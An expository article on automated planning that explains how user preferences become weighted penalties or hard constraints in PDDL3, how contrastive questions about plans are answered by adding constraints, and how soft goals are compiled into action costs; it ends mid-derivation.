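# Turning soft user preferences into costs a planner can minimise, and the limits of treating requests as hard constraints

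## Plans, costs, hard constraints and preferences

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to achieve a goal. A program called a planner takes a description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, and searches for steps that lead from the start to the goal. The problems range from choosing which rocks a Mars rover should visit to finding a safe order for changing the settings of several hundred routers.

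People who want a plan usually have a goal and also wishes about what the plan should include or how it should go. They would give up many of these wishes if meeting them took too much time, fuel or money. One way to handle such a wish is to add a penalty to the cost of any plan that doesn't satisfy it, so that the planner can weigh the wish against those other costs. Another is to require every plan to satisfy the wish. This is easier to write down, but it can produce a needlessly bad plan or no plan at all.

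### What a planning model contains

A planner works only from its planning model, the formal description of the problem. For example, a visitor is spending a day in a town and must be at the station by evening. A small model of the day needs four true-or-false facts: the visitor is in town, is at the station, has seen the museum, and has seen the gallery. In the morning, only "in town" is true. The three possible actions are visiting the museum, visiting the gallery and going to the station.

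Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, write such a model as a tuple $\langle F, I, O, G, c\rangle$, where $F$ is the set of facts, $I$ the facts that hold at the start, $O$ the actions, $G$ the goal facts, and $c$ a function that gives each action a cost of zero or more. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and lists of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. All other facts stay the same. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and which ends in a state where all the goal facts are true. In the day trip, both visits require "in town" and going to the station makes it false, so any visit has to come before the departure, without a separate rule for the order.

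The cost of a plan $\pi$ is the sum of the costs of its actions:

$$c(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{|\pi|}c(a_i)$$

If every action costs 1, this is just the length of the plan.

Real models can be almost as small. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (Wang, Zhang and Mahajan, 2026) describes SMOOTHIE, a system for planning large changes to computer networks. Its model has one fact per configuration update, recording whether the update has been applied, and one kind of action, which applies an update. The goal is to have every update applied, and the precondition of each step is that the network is in a safe state. Working out that safety condition is the laborious part. Once it is in the model, general-purpose planners can search for a plan.

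A model's vocabulary is the set of facts, quantities, actions and objects it defines, and goals and costs can refer only to these. SMOOTHIE's basic model has no fact about which engineer is on shift, so users cannot express a preference for sparing the night crew as a goal or a cost.

### What a wish is worth

Being at the station by evening is a hard constraint because a plan that misses the train is useless, however pleasant the day. Seeing the museum and seeing the gallery are preferences. In *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2005) define a soft constraint, their term for a preference, as a condition the user would like to see satisfied but accepts may fail because it costs too much or conflicts with something else. A soft goal is a preference about the plan's final state, while a trajectory preference is about what happens on the way, such as seeing the museum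 before the gallery.

A weight says how much a preference is worth. Suppose the museum is worth 10 to the visitor and adds 4 to the cost of the day, while the gallery is worth 6 and adds 8. Worth and cost have to be in the same unit, or subtracting one from the other means nothing. The trip to the station is part of every plan, so its cost can be set at zero, and all the plans below leave time for the train. The net benefit of a plan is the total weight of the preferences it satisfies minus the cost of its actions:

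$$u(\pi)=\sum_{p\,:\,\pi\models p}u(p)-c(\pi)$$

Here $\pi\models p$ means that preference $p$ holds at the end of plan $\pi$. The day trip has four plans worth comparing.

| Plan | Worth of the visits | Cost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum only | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery only | 6 | 8 | −2 |

Visiting the gallery costs 2 more than it is worth in any plan, so the best plan is to see the museum and leave. It would include the gallery only if the gallery's weight rose above 8.

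If both visits are hard constraints, the only valid plan includes both, and the visitor gets a net benefit of 4 instead of the 6 that was available. The planner cannot detect this loss, because the plan is the cheapest one that satisfies the constraints. If there is also a spending limit of 10, no valid plan exists, because both visits together cost 12. The planner then reports failure, although the visitor could have seen the museum for 4.

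Both of these failures led researchers to soft goals. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes the spending-limit case as it arose at NASA. Space telescopes receive far more observation requests than they can carry out, and a Mars rover has time and energy for only a few of the targets geologists want it to reach. Planners at the time took one fixed list of goals and failed unless they could achieve all of them. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel et al., 2004) named the net-benefit problem. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) explains how the two terms differ in emphasis. "Over-subscription" suggests that the planner cannot achieve every goal, while "partial satisfaction" covers the case where it can but should not.

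In one example, a truck carries three packages, and four towns each want one. The deliveries are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100, and the best plan skips the town worth 50. A planner that treats all four deliveries as hard goals cannot succeed, because there are only three packages.

The day trip is simpler than most real problems because each visit has a fixed cost, whatever else the visitor does. In Smith's rover example, costs depend on which goals are combined. The rover has eight units of energy, and the separate estimates are 7 for a rock sample at one site, 5 for a photograph there and 5 for a photograph at a second site. On those figures it can do only one of the three. But it can actually take the sample and the photograph at the same site, or both photographs, because most of each estimate is for driving, and the targets share the drive. Likewise, if the gallery stood next door to the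 museum and the two together cost 9 instead of 12, seeing both would have a net benefit of 7 and would be the best plan. So a planner generally has to search over combinations of wishes rather than evaluate each wish separately, and the number of combinations doubles with each added wish.

### How PDDL3 writes a preference

The standard notation for planning models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Gerevini and Long designed version 3 for the 2006 round of the International Planning Competition, where research groups run their planners on shared problems, and it was this version that added preferences. The parts of the day trip that matter look like this (text after a semicolon is a comment):

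```
(:action visit-museum
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (in-town)
  :effect (and (seen-museum)
               (increase (total-cost) 4)))    ; the visit costs 4

(:goal (and (at-station)                      ; hard
            (preference museum (seen-museum)) ; soft
            (preference gallery (seen-gallery))))

(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost)
     (* 10 (is-violated museum))              ; 10 if missed
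     (* 6 (is-violated gallery))))            ; 6 if missed
```

The word `preference` names a condition and makes it optional, so a plan can violate the condition and still be valid. IPC-5's *PDDL3.0*, the competition organisers' page on the language, describes preferences as affecting the quality of a plan without restricting which plans are valid. The `:metric` line, PDDL's form of the cost function, defines that quality. In this line, `is-violated` equals 0 if the plan satisfies the named preference and 1 if it does not, and the number in front is the weight.

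For the four plans, the metric is 10 (museum only), 12 (both), 16 (neither) and 18 (gallery only). Each figure is the total of the two weights, 16, minus the plan's net benefit. This relation holds in general, because the weights a plan forfeits are the total minus the weights it collects. Minimising the metric therefore selects the same plan as maximising net benefit, and Keyder and Geffner use this equivalence to rewrite soft goals as ordinary action costs.

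The way a preference is encoded can change what it means. PDDL3 checks a preference in the `:goal` block against the final state only, so the model needs a fact like `seen-museum`, which stays true after the visit. If the preference were "at the museum" instead, every valid plan would violate it, because every valid plan ends at the station. Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* gives the example of tourists who should all see Paris. A single preference for the whole group incurs one penalty whether one tourist or three miss Paris, while a separate preference for each tourist incurs one penalty for every person who misses it. The English sentence does not show which the user meant.

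A preference in this version of the language is also all or nothing, so ten minutes in the museum either counts as seeing it or does not. Other formulations allow degrees of violation. *ASTOR* (2026), which is about turning verbal descriptions of problems with soft constraints into mathematical descriptions, gives every preference a violation function that is zero when the solution satisfies the preference and grows as the solution gets further from satisfying it.

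The spending limit, `(<= (total-cost) 10)`, is a hard constraint on a quantity, and not every planner accepts one. For the 2008 competition (IPC-2008), the organisers defined a reduced cost feature, `:action-costs`, for planners without general support for numbers. It lets actions add to `total-cost` but doesn't allow numbers in goals or preconditions, or `is-violated` in the metric. The day-trip metric needs the fuller `:fluents` feature, along with `:preferences`.

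### Choosing the numbers

PDDL3 leaves the weights to whoever writes the model, and an example from Gerevini and Long shows how much they affect the choice of plan. A worker has three jobs to finish and would like to take a coffee break, preferably when colleagues take theirs, and to review a paper. Getting home at a reasonable time matters more than the review or the company. In the metric, each hour adds 5, missing the break with colleagues adds 4, taking no break at all adds a further 2, and leaving the paper unreviewed adds 1. A four-hour plan with no break and no review scores 27, a six-hour plan with the review and a solitary coffee scores 34, and an eight-hour plan with everything scores 40. The lowest score wins, so the worker goes home after four hours without coffee or the review. That may be the right plan, but the metric has turned "matters more" into a rate per hour, at which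 all three wishes together are worth less than an hour and a half.

Writing "this always comes first" as a weight is harder still, because the weight has to exceed any cost a plan could incur, and the modeller may not know how high that is. Gerevini and Long suggest minimising `is-violated` plus $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the total time. The time term stays below 1, so it can break ties but never outweigh the preference, provided every plan takes at least one unit of time.

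Strict priority tiers avoid the problem. *ASTOR* describes them as one of two common formulations, alongside weighted penalties. The planner minimises violations in the top tier, then in the next, and considers the ordinary cost last. With the museum in the top tier and the gallery below it, the visitor without a spending limit sees both, because the planner does not drop a wish to reduce cost. This is again the plan with net benefit 4. Under the limit of 10, tiers do better than hard constraints because the planner drops the gallery and keeps the museum.

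Some conditions belong among the hard constraints. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning puzzles, uses PDDL3 for rules such as never unlocking the green door, and a plan that breaks one of these rules is wrong. In practice, a model often mixes hard constraints and preferences. When Wang and colleagues showed network operators the plans SMOOTHIE had produced, the operators remarked that the plans would temporarily reduce the number of equivalent routes for traffic. The researchers added a preference against this. SMOOTHIE returned the same plans because the preference conflicted with a safety condition, and the operators still valued them. If the researchers had made the preference a hard constraint, SMOOTHIE would have found no plan.

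### Requests, questions about a plan, and elicitation questions

Users and planning systems exchange several kinds of message that can all go by the name "query", and they call for different treatment.

Before planning starts, a person or program has to decide which parts of a user's request are hard. Suppose a visitor says, "Get me to the station by evening, and I'd like to see the museum and the gallery." Asking for the gallery does not show that it is mandatory, because people request things they would happily do without. The literature's terms can obscure the need for this decision. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) uses "requests" as another name for hard goals and reserves "preferences" for wishes that are not mandatory.

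After the planner has finished, a user may ask why the plan doesn't include the gallery. Without a spending limit, the reason is that adding the gallery lowers the net benefit from 6 to 4. With the limit of 10, the reason is that no plan can include both the museum and the gallery. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a minimal unsolvable subset as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The museum and the gallery form such a set. These sets carry no weights, so they show that one of the visits must be dropped but not which one the visitor would miss less.

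In an elicitation question, the system asks the user something such as "Would you pay 8 to see the gallery?" If the user says no, the system knows that the gallery's weight is below 8, which is enough to drop it. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers, and had the travellers try two AI tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor. The agents probed for preferences and resolved ambiguities before settling on a trip. The tools tended to rush to an itinerary and respond only to what the traveller had spelled out. The sample is small and the sessions with travellers date from 2024, so current assistants may well ask more questions.

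The same words can belong to more than one kind. "Why not the gallery?" may be a question about the plan or a late request from someone who has just realised how much they want to go. If the system treats it as a request and adds the gallery as a hard constraint, a visitor who was only curious ends up with the plan worth 4.

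## Questions about a plan answered by adding hard constraints

When a visitor asks why the day's plan leaves out the gallery, a system can make the gallery a hard constraint, run the planner again and show the two plans side by side. The visitor can then see what they would have to give up to include the gallery, and choose the plan they prefer without anyone having to say beforehand how much the gallery is worth.

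Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, suggested answering questions like "Why didn't you satisfy this preference?" by planning again with the preference enforced and comparing the results. Smith expected a planner to face such questions at meetings like those held for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. During the first year of the mission, planetary geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to settle what a rover would do the next day. They couldn't give a planner a list of weighted goals because they had no clear idea of what the rover could achieve, how much one goal was worth compared with another, or what they themselves preferred. They worked these out by proposing options and examining them. Smith expected that questioning them directly would annoy them and get results very slowly. They tended instead to look at a plan and pick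 out the parts they wanted to keep or change.

### From a question to a new planning model

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, worked this suggestion out in detail. They deal with contrastive questions, which ask why the plan contains A rather than some alternative B. The system turns B into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning model and runs the planner on the result, which they call a model restriction. If $\Pi$ is the original model and $\phi$ is a condition that a plan either meets or doesn't, the restricted model $\Pi\times\phi$ has to satisfy

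$$\text{plans}(\Pi\times\phi)\subseteq\{\pi\in\text{plans}(\Pi):\pi\models\phi\}$$

In words, every plan for the new model is also a plan for the old one, and it meets the condition.

Since the result is an ordinary planning model, the same planner can solve it. The system checks the new plan against the original model, then displays both plans with their costs and highlights the differences. The user can stop there, add another constraint by asking about the new plan, or go back to an earlier model and try something else. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) described an earlier version and argued for building it as a wrapper around whatever planner people already use. This way, users in safety-critical work such as oil-well drilling get explanations from the planner and model they already trust.

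Krarup and colleagues' example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload onto it, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. The two robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time. The cost function is the plan's total duration. In the best plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1, then moves to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. This takes 20.003 minutes (the thousandths come from tiny gaps the planner leaves between actions).

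Tom's last move looks pointless, because both shelves are ready by then. Suppose a user asks, "Why does Tom go from shelf 1 to shelf 2?" To answer, the system needs a model in which Tom can't make that move. It invents a new fact meaning "this move has not happened", makes the fact true at the start, and changes the move action so that every move deletes its own fact. It then adds the fact to the goal. In PDDL, the changes look roughly like this:

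```
(:init ...
  (not-done-move Tom sh1 sh2))      ; new: true at the start

(:durative-action goto_waypoint
  :parameters (?v - robot ?from ?to - waypoint)
  ...                               ; duration and conditions as before
  :effect (and ...
    (at start                       ; new: a move deletes its own fact
      (not (not-done-move ?v ?from ?to)))))

(:goal (and (pallet_at p1 sh6)
            (pallet_at p2 sh1)
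            (not-done-move Tom sh1 sh2)))   ; new: still true at the end
```

No action can make the fact true again, so any plan in which Tom makes the move fails to achieve the goal. All other moves work as before.

The new plan takes 23.502 minutes. Tom can no longer step aside to shelf 2, so he goes back to shelf 6, picks up the second pallet and delivers it himself, and Jerry has to wait until shelf 6 is free. So the purpose of the move in the original plan was to get Tom out of Jerry's way, which saved about three and a half minutes.

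### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions such a system needs to handle, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people from outside the field and showed them animations of three plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. The researchers sorted 151 of the 168 (90%) into seven types and wrote a compilation for each. For each type, the table gives the number of questions, the constraint that the system adds, and how long the new plan takes for an example in the warehouse.

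| Question | Number asked | Constraint | New plan (original: 20.003 min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | A must not happen | 23.502 |
| Why A at this point, and not B? | 35 | Keep the plan up to this point, do B, then plan the rest again | No plan |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A must happen | 23.502 |
| Why is A before B, and not after? | 10 | A may happen only after B | 27.503 |
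| Why is A outside this time window? | 6 | A may happen only inside the window | 23.502 |
| Why is A at this time, and not at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | A must happen, and only in the new period | 27.501 |
| Why is A not inside this time window? | 2 | A must happen inside the window at least once | No plan |

The 90% figure is partly due to how the researchers classified the questions. They counted a plain "Why A?" as contrastive by reading it as "Why A rather than not A?" In 35 questions, the participant did have a specific alternative in mind, as when someone said the fisherman in the boat should have picked up the daughter. For the second and third videos, the researchers also told people to ask only about decisions and actions in the plan. This probably affected the figure less, because 65 of the 67 questions about the first video, where people could ask anything, were also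 "why" questions.

A system that only displays an alternative plan doesn't have to decide whether a question was a request. It adds the constraint to a copy of the model and keeps the original plan in case the user was only asking.

A planner can also meet a constraint in a way the user would find silly. When the user wants Jerry to deliver the pallets in the opposite order, the new plan gives one delivery to Tom, so Jerry no longer delivers both. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner sends him to set it up for no reason and then continues with the original plan, taking 23.004 minutes in total. Cashmore and colleagues had run into the same problem when a user wanted Tom to pick up a pallet and the new plan had him pick it up and put it straight back down.

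Krarup and colleagues tried a stronger compilation that requires the requested action to contribute to reaching a goal. For shelf 4, it produced a 29.003-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. This technically makes setting up the shelf a necessary step in the delivery. It's hard to specify in a planning language that an action should serve a good purpose, and it isn't always clear that the user wants this. Krarup and colleagues point out that someone might ask about an extra action just to see whether the plan has room for it.

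### Speed, and the second user study

A system that answers questions in conversation has to reply quickly, so Krarup and colleagues measured how much the added constraints slow a planner down. They took twelve problems from planning competitions and generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in total. The planner had three minutes for each question (six for one slow problem). The median increase in the time to find a first plan was below four seconds for every problem, but individual results varied far more. One constraint added 117 seconds, while another saved 245 seconds by ruling out an unproductive part of the search.

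The planner found no plan within the limit in 86 of the 840 cases, and the medians exclude these cases. Thirty of the 86 were "Why is A in the plan?" questions. A quarter of the test questions of this type failed, the highest rate of the seven types, and it was the type people asked most often. Stacking constraints did less harm than one might expect. The researchers added twelve constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems, and the planner could still find a plan within five minutes for 20 of the problems with all twelve in place.

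In the second user study, 20 volunteers imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned the plan until they were satisfied or stopped finding it useful. Ten saw the old and new plans with the differences in colour and the costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the plans without these aids. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and the second 3.7. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 with the highlighting and 3 without it, a statistically significant difference. Both groups could ask questions, so the study tested the display and not the value of being able to ask. Several participants also wanted reasons, which two plans side by side don't supply. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

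### Where added constraints fall short

Adding a constraint can rule out plans, for instance by forbidding an action in certain situations, but it can't allow plans that the model already excludes. Suppose the model wrongly forbids Jerry from setting up a shelf while carrying a pallet. A user who knows that Jerry can do both at once can't get the plan they have in mind by adding constraints.

Adding a constraint sometimes leaves no possible plan, as happens in two of the seven warehouse examples. If Tom loads a pallet when he should be setting up shelf 6, both robots end up carrying pallets with no shelf ready, so neither can ever unload. A person can work this out for a small warehouse. Krarup and colleagues' system doesn't explain such failures, so the user has to return to an earlier plan or try a different constraint. A planner that runs out of time also returns no plan, so the user may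 not know whether the request was impossible or just hard to plan for.

The cost function stays the same, which is a serious gap because users often disagree with the cost function itself. Krarup and colleagues themselves cite Smith's argument that questions about mission plans often arise from differences in preferences between the users and the planner. Suppose the warehouse manager asks about Tom's move to shelf 2 because driving wears out the robots. The system forbids the move and looks for the fastest plan without it. The robots drive for a total of 24 minutes in both plans, so the new plan takes three and a half minutes longer without reducing wear. The manager needed to add a cost on driving, but the system has no way to request one.

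Users also have to express their questions in terms the planner's model contains. Krarup and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a pallet took so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6. Their model has no term for the time between two actions. The user can approximate the question by adding constraints that bring the loading and unloading closer together in time, but has to work out which constraints will do this.

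Finally, the constraints don't carry over to the next problem. "Tom must not go from shelf 1 to shelf 2" made sense for one set of deliveries, but if the pallets are somewhere else tomorrow, the same rule could be irrelevant or could block the only sensible route. A weight on driving would still apply. However, Smith reports that the rover scientists' preferences depended heavily on the rover's state, the available resources and the other goals under consideration, so weights collected one day might not have suited the next day either.

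Krarup and colleagues argue that users whose preferences are missing from the model can add constraints until the plan suits them, without stating those preferences. The manager who worries about wear, for example, can keep forbidding moves until the robots drive less. The researchers also argue that a user can reach any valid plan this way, since replacing one action after another will eventually leave only that plan.

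This is true, but it guarantees success only to someone who could already write the plan down action by action. For everybody else, success depends on how many questions it takes. Krarup and colleagues say that the participants in their second study quickly converged on the plans they wanted. Those participants were playing warehouse employees, though, and were told to reach a satisfactory understanding of the plan. The system can't check whether users have the plan they want or understand it well enough, because it has no access to what they want and can't distinguish a user who is happy with the last plan from one who has given up.

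### The price of a wish

The constraints don't change the cost function, but the answers still contain information about costs. Let $C$ be the cost of the best plan, and suppose this plan violates some wish. Let $D$ be the cost of the best plan that satisfies the wish. $D$ can't be lower than $C$, because $C$ is the lowest cost among all plans, including those that satisfy the wish.

Now remove the hard constraint and charge a penalty $w$ to every plan that violates the wish. The best of these plans costs $C+w$, and the best plan that satisfies the wish still costs $D$. The planner will therefore satisfy the wish if

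$$D<C+w,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad w>D-C$$

A penalty smaller than $D-C$ has no effect on the plan, and at exactly $D-C$ the two plans tie. A system that answers questions by adding hard constraints has already computed both $C$ and $D$, so it can get the break-even penalty for violating the wish by subtraction.

Requiring Tom's move to shelf 2 adds $23.502-20.003=3.499$ minutes. For the day trip, the comparison should use the full metric, including penalties for missed preferences. The metric is 10 for the museum alone and 12 for both visits, so requiring the gallery raises it by 2. The gallery's weight, currently 6, must therefore rise by more than 2 before the planner includes the visit. Requiring the gallery also lowers net benefit by 2, from 6 to 4.

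The user's choice between the two warehouse plans then puts a bound on the weight. A user who keeps the new plan values sparing Tom the move at 3.499 minutes or more, and one who goes back to the old plan values it at no more than that. Krarup and colleagues' planner doesn't use this information, though a system could learn weights from such choices.

Knowing what a plan must give up to satisfy a request is useful even when nobody can measure the loss and the request's value in the same unit. Smith criticised research on net benefit for neglecting problems where actions use limited resources, such as energy or data storage, that planners can't directly compare with the value of a scientific goal. A scientist who couldn't express a photograph's value in units of energy may still be able to decide whether to use the last twelve units on it.

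The derivation of these costs assumes that the planner finds the best plan both times, but on large problems planners often don't. In one of the competition problems, adding a constraint produced a plan that cost 84.83 less than the original, which had cost 256.171. This shows that the original plan was poor, which is useful to know, but the negative figure doesn't measure the cost of the user's wish.

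The compilation can also distort how much a constraint appears to add to the plan's cost. Under the definition of a model restriction, every plan for the new model must meet the constraint, but the new model may exclude some plans that meet it. The compilation for "Why A at this point, and not B?" fixes the plan up to that point, so the planner can't rearrange the earlier steps to suit B, and the added cost may come out too high. The added cost also depends on how the system interprets the request. Having Tom set up shelf 4 adds 3.001 minutes if he only has to do it, and 9 minutes if it has to serve a purpose.

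The net benefit lost by requiring a visit also changes with the circumstances, even if the user's wishes stay the same. If the visitor has a spending limit of 10, requiring the gallery forces out the museum. Net benefit then drops from 6 to −2, a loss of 8 instead of 2. A system also can't simply add up the losses from several wishes. Suppose the gallery is next door to the museum and visiting both costs 9. Starting from a day with no visits and no weights, requiring the museum alone reduces net benefit by 4 and requiring the gallery alone reduces it by 8, but requiring both reduces it by 9, not 12.

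For any one problem, a hard constraint produces the same result as a penalty larger than the price, $D$, so a user who has seen and accepted the price loses nothing by making the wish hard. This can change if the constraint stays in the model and the price rises. A visitor who values the gallery at 9 should accept a price of 8 today. If a special exhibition raises the price to 80 next week, a planner with a penalty of 9 will skip the gallery, but one with the hard constraint will still include it. If no plan can satisfy the wish, $D$ doesn't exist, and no penalty is large enough to get the visitor into the gallery.

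### Explaining which wishes conflict

A user's choice between two plans shows how much they value a wish only if the plans don't differ in other ways that matter to them, but plans often do. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) criticise answering a question with a single alternative plan, because that plan may contain changes unrelated to the question. Their system instead reports what all the plans that satisfy the request have in common. It doesn't use weights, because they assume that the user's preferences are hard to specify.

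In their example, two trucks have to deliver three packages. One truck has no fuel and the other has 13 units. If the user asks why the plan doesn't deliver package 0, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up package 1 or package 2. With 16 units of fuel, the trucks could deliver all three. The three packages form a minimal unsolvable subset, as the museum and the gallery do under the spending limit. One such subset can answer several questions. If the user asks about delivering packages 0 and 1 together, the same subset shows that this would mean giving up package 2.

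To find the minimal sets, the system can start with all the soft goals and use a planner to check whether any plan achieves them together. If none does, it removes one goal at a time, tests the smaller sets, and repeats this for every unachievable set it finds. An unachievable set is minimal if all its smaller subsets are achievable. The system can also start from the empty set and add goals, which is faster when only a few goals fit together. In the worst case, the number of planner runs doubles with every extra goal.

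A specific question reduces the number of sets to test, because the system makes the goals in the question hard and looks for conflicts only among the remaining soft goals. Like Krarup and colleagues' system, it first turns the question into a hard constraint, but it then reports on all the remaining plans, while their system shows only one.

The original version of this approach could handle goals and simple conditions on which actions a plan uses. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler et al.) added conditions on what happens over the course of a plan, as well as much faster algorithms. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) applies the method to users who revise their wishes step by step. When the latest revision makes the problem unsolvable, the system shows only the conflicts that involve a newly added wish, so that the user can judge that decision.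 *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning assistant that follows up with a question when the user proposes actions that don't all fit into one plan. It lists the subsets that do fit and asks which the user prefers. In a firefighting example, one option is to deploy the big engines and address the media.

Explanations of this kind cover what is possible, but they can miss that a possible plan is too expensive. Without a spending limit, a plan can include both the museum and the gallery, so a system that only looks for conflicts would tell the visitor that they can add the gallery without giving up anything. That is true of their other goals, but the gallery visit still costs more than it is worth. The system considers costs only if somebody sets a limit or includes a statement about cost among the properties to check. Eifler and colleagues' general framework allows this, and they give the example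 of an answer that a goal would require either giving up another goal or using more than 100 units of energy.

### Asking about conflicts in ordinary language

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* adds a chat interface to this method. The user selects the goals the next plan must achieve, and the planner either finds a plan or reports that none exists. The user can then ask about goals the plan leaves out, or why no plan exists.

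Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The current plan includes the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A language model classifies this as a "how" question about the dinner goal. Conventional algorithms then look for correction sets, which are the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. Here the only correction set that keeps dinner contains just the match. Another language model turns this result into a reply that the parent would need to cancel the match.

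The language models translate in both directions and suggest questions, but they don't search for plans or compute conflicts. If the user mentions a new wish, such as never taking the children shopping, another language model writes it as a formula in the planner's vocabulary or reports that the vocabulary can't express it.

In a user study, 131 people used the system to plan an afternoon for a family. There were 19 possible activities, each with a utility between 1 and 3, and far too little time for all of them. The activities produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 correction sets. Participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination that was possible, and earned a bonus for getting close. They could see the utilities, but the planner and the language models did not have access to them. Sixty-six people used the chat interface, and the other 65 picked questions from a fixed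 list and got answers from templates.

The two groups did about equally well. The best possible total was 27, and the average was 20.8 with the chat interface and 20.5 with the templates. Ten people in the chat group and nine in the template group found the best combination. The chat group rated their interface as significantly more helpful. In that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), which wasn't the case in the template group. More motivated participants may have both asked more questions and scored higher, so the correlation doesn't show that the questions caused the higher scores.

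With the utilities, the system could have solved the task by itself. All 19 activities together are worth 37, and the system had computed all the correction sets in advance. It could have added up the value of the activities in each set and dropped the set worth the least, which is worth 10, leaving a plan worth 27. The average participant ended up about 6 points below that. However, the experiment favoured weights because it gave every participant an exact number for every wish. The method of asking questions is meant for people who don't have such numbers. They may still know that they would rather miss the hairdresser than a drink with friends, and for them a list of what has to go may be enough.

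GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from April 2025, interpreted the questions. It got both the type of question and the goal right for 91 of 100 sampled questions, and current models would probably do better. Most of its mistakes were unnecessary requests for clarification or questions sent to the wrong part of the system. People chose 62% of their questions from the system's suggestions, which the researchers had added after participants in a pilot study often struggled to think of anything to ask. To give everyone the same task, the researchers switched off the part of the system that translates new wishes, so nobody could bring up a wish outside the existing 19.

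## Turning soft goals into action costs

Many planners accept only hard goals and action costs, so they can't use the PDDL3 metric for the day trip, which penalises missed visits. Keyder and Geffner's method moves these penalties into the costs of a few extra actions, which lets such planners handle soft goals without changes to their code. The method is a compilation, meaning that it mechanically rewrites one planning problem into another whose best plans correspond to those of the original.

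Edelkamp had already published a compilation in 2006 that gave each soft goal a number, 0 or 1, and put these numbers in the metric. This removed the soft goals, but the metric then depended on the plan's final state, which the estimates that guide a planner's search couldn't handle.

### The collect and forgo actions

For each soft goal, the compiled problem has a new hard goal, which is to settle whether the plan achieved the soft goal. There are two ways to settle the museum. The "collect" action is free, but the visitor must have seen the museum. The "forgo" action is for a visitor who hasn't seen it, and costs 10, the museum's weight. In PDDL, the additions look like this:

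```
(:action end
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (normal-mode)
  :effect (and (end-mode) (not (normal-mode))))

(:action collect-museum
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (seen-museum)
                     (museum-unsettled))
  :effect (and (museum-settled)
               (not (museum-unsettled))))      ; free

(:action forgo-museum
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (not (seen-museum))
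                     (museum-unsettled))
  :effect (and (museum-settled)
               (not (museum-unsettled))
               (increase (total-cost) 10)))    ; the weight

(:goal (and (at-station)
            (museum-settled) (gallery-settled)))

(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The gallery gets the same pair of actions, with a cost of 6 for forgoing it. The new model contains no preferences or `is-violated` expressions, so the reduced `:action-costs` feature from the 2008 competition is enough for its metric.

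The end action is needed because a soft goal is about the state in which the plan finishes. Without it, a truck with three packages for four towns could deliver a package to one town, collect for that town, then take the same package to another town and collect again. To prevent this, the problem starts in "normal mode", and every original action also requires normal mode. The end action switches to "end mode", which collect and forgo both require, and no action switches back. For each soft goal, collect and forgo both require an `unsettled` fact and delete it, so a plan contains exactly one of the two. Every compiled plan is therefore an ordinary plan, then the end action, then one collect or forgo action per soft goal.

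The order of these last actions doesn't affect the cost, but a planner might waste time trying different orders. With ten soft goals, there are 3,628,800 ways to finish the same plan. Keyder and Geffner allow only one order, chosen arbitrarily, by requiring the planner to settle each soft goal before the next. In the day trip, both gallery actions would get `museum-settled` as an extra precondition.

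A plan can always forgo a soft goal that it hasn't achieved, so the compiled problem has a solution whenever the hard goals can be achieved. The compilation adds only two actions per soft goal, plus the end action. The planner still has to find the best combination of soft goals, but it does so as part of its normal search for a low-cost plan.

### Why the ranking of plans stays the same

Let $\pi$ be a plan for the original problem and $\pi'$ the same plan with the end, collect and forgo actions added. The added actions don't change any of the original facts, so if $\pi$ achieves the hard goals, $\pi'$ does too. For the same reason, removing the added actions from any plan for the compiled problem leaves a valid plan for the original problem.

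The end and collect actions are free, so $\pi'$ costs as much as $\pi$ plus the weights of the soft goals that $\pi$ fails to achieve. These are all the weights minus the ones that $\pi$ earns:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c'(\pi') &= c(\pi)+\sum_{p\,:\,\pi\not\models p}u(p)\\
&= c(\pi)+\sum_{p}u(p)-\sum_{p\,:\,\pi\models p}u(p)\\
&= \sum_{p}u(p)-u(\pi)
\end{aligned}
$$

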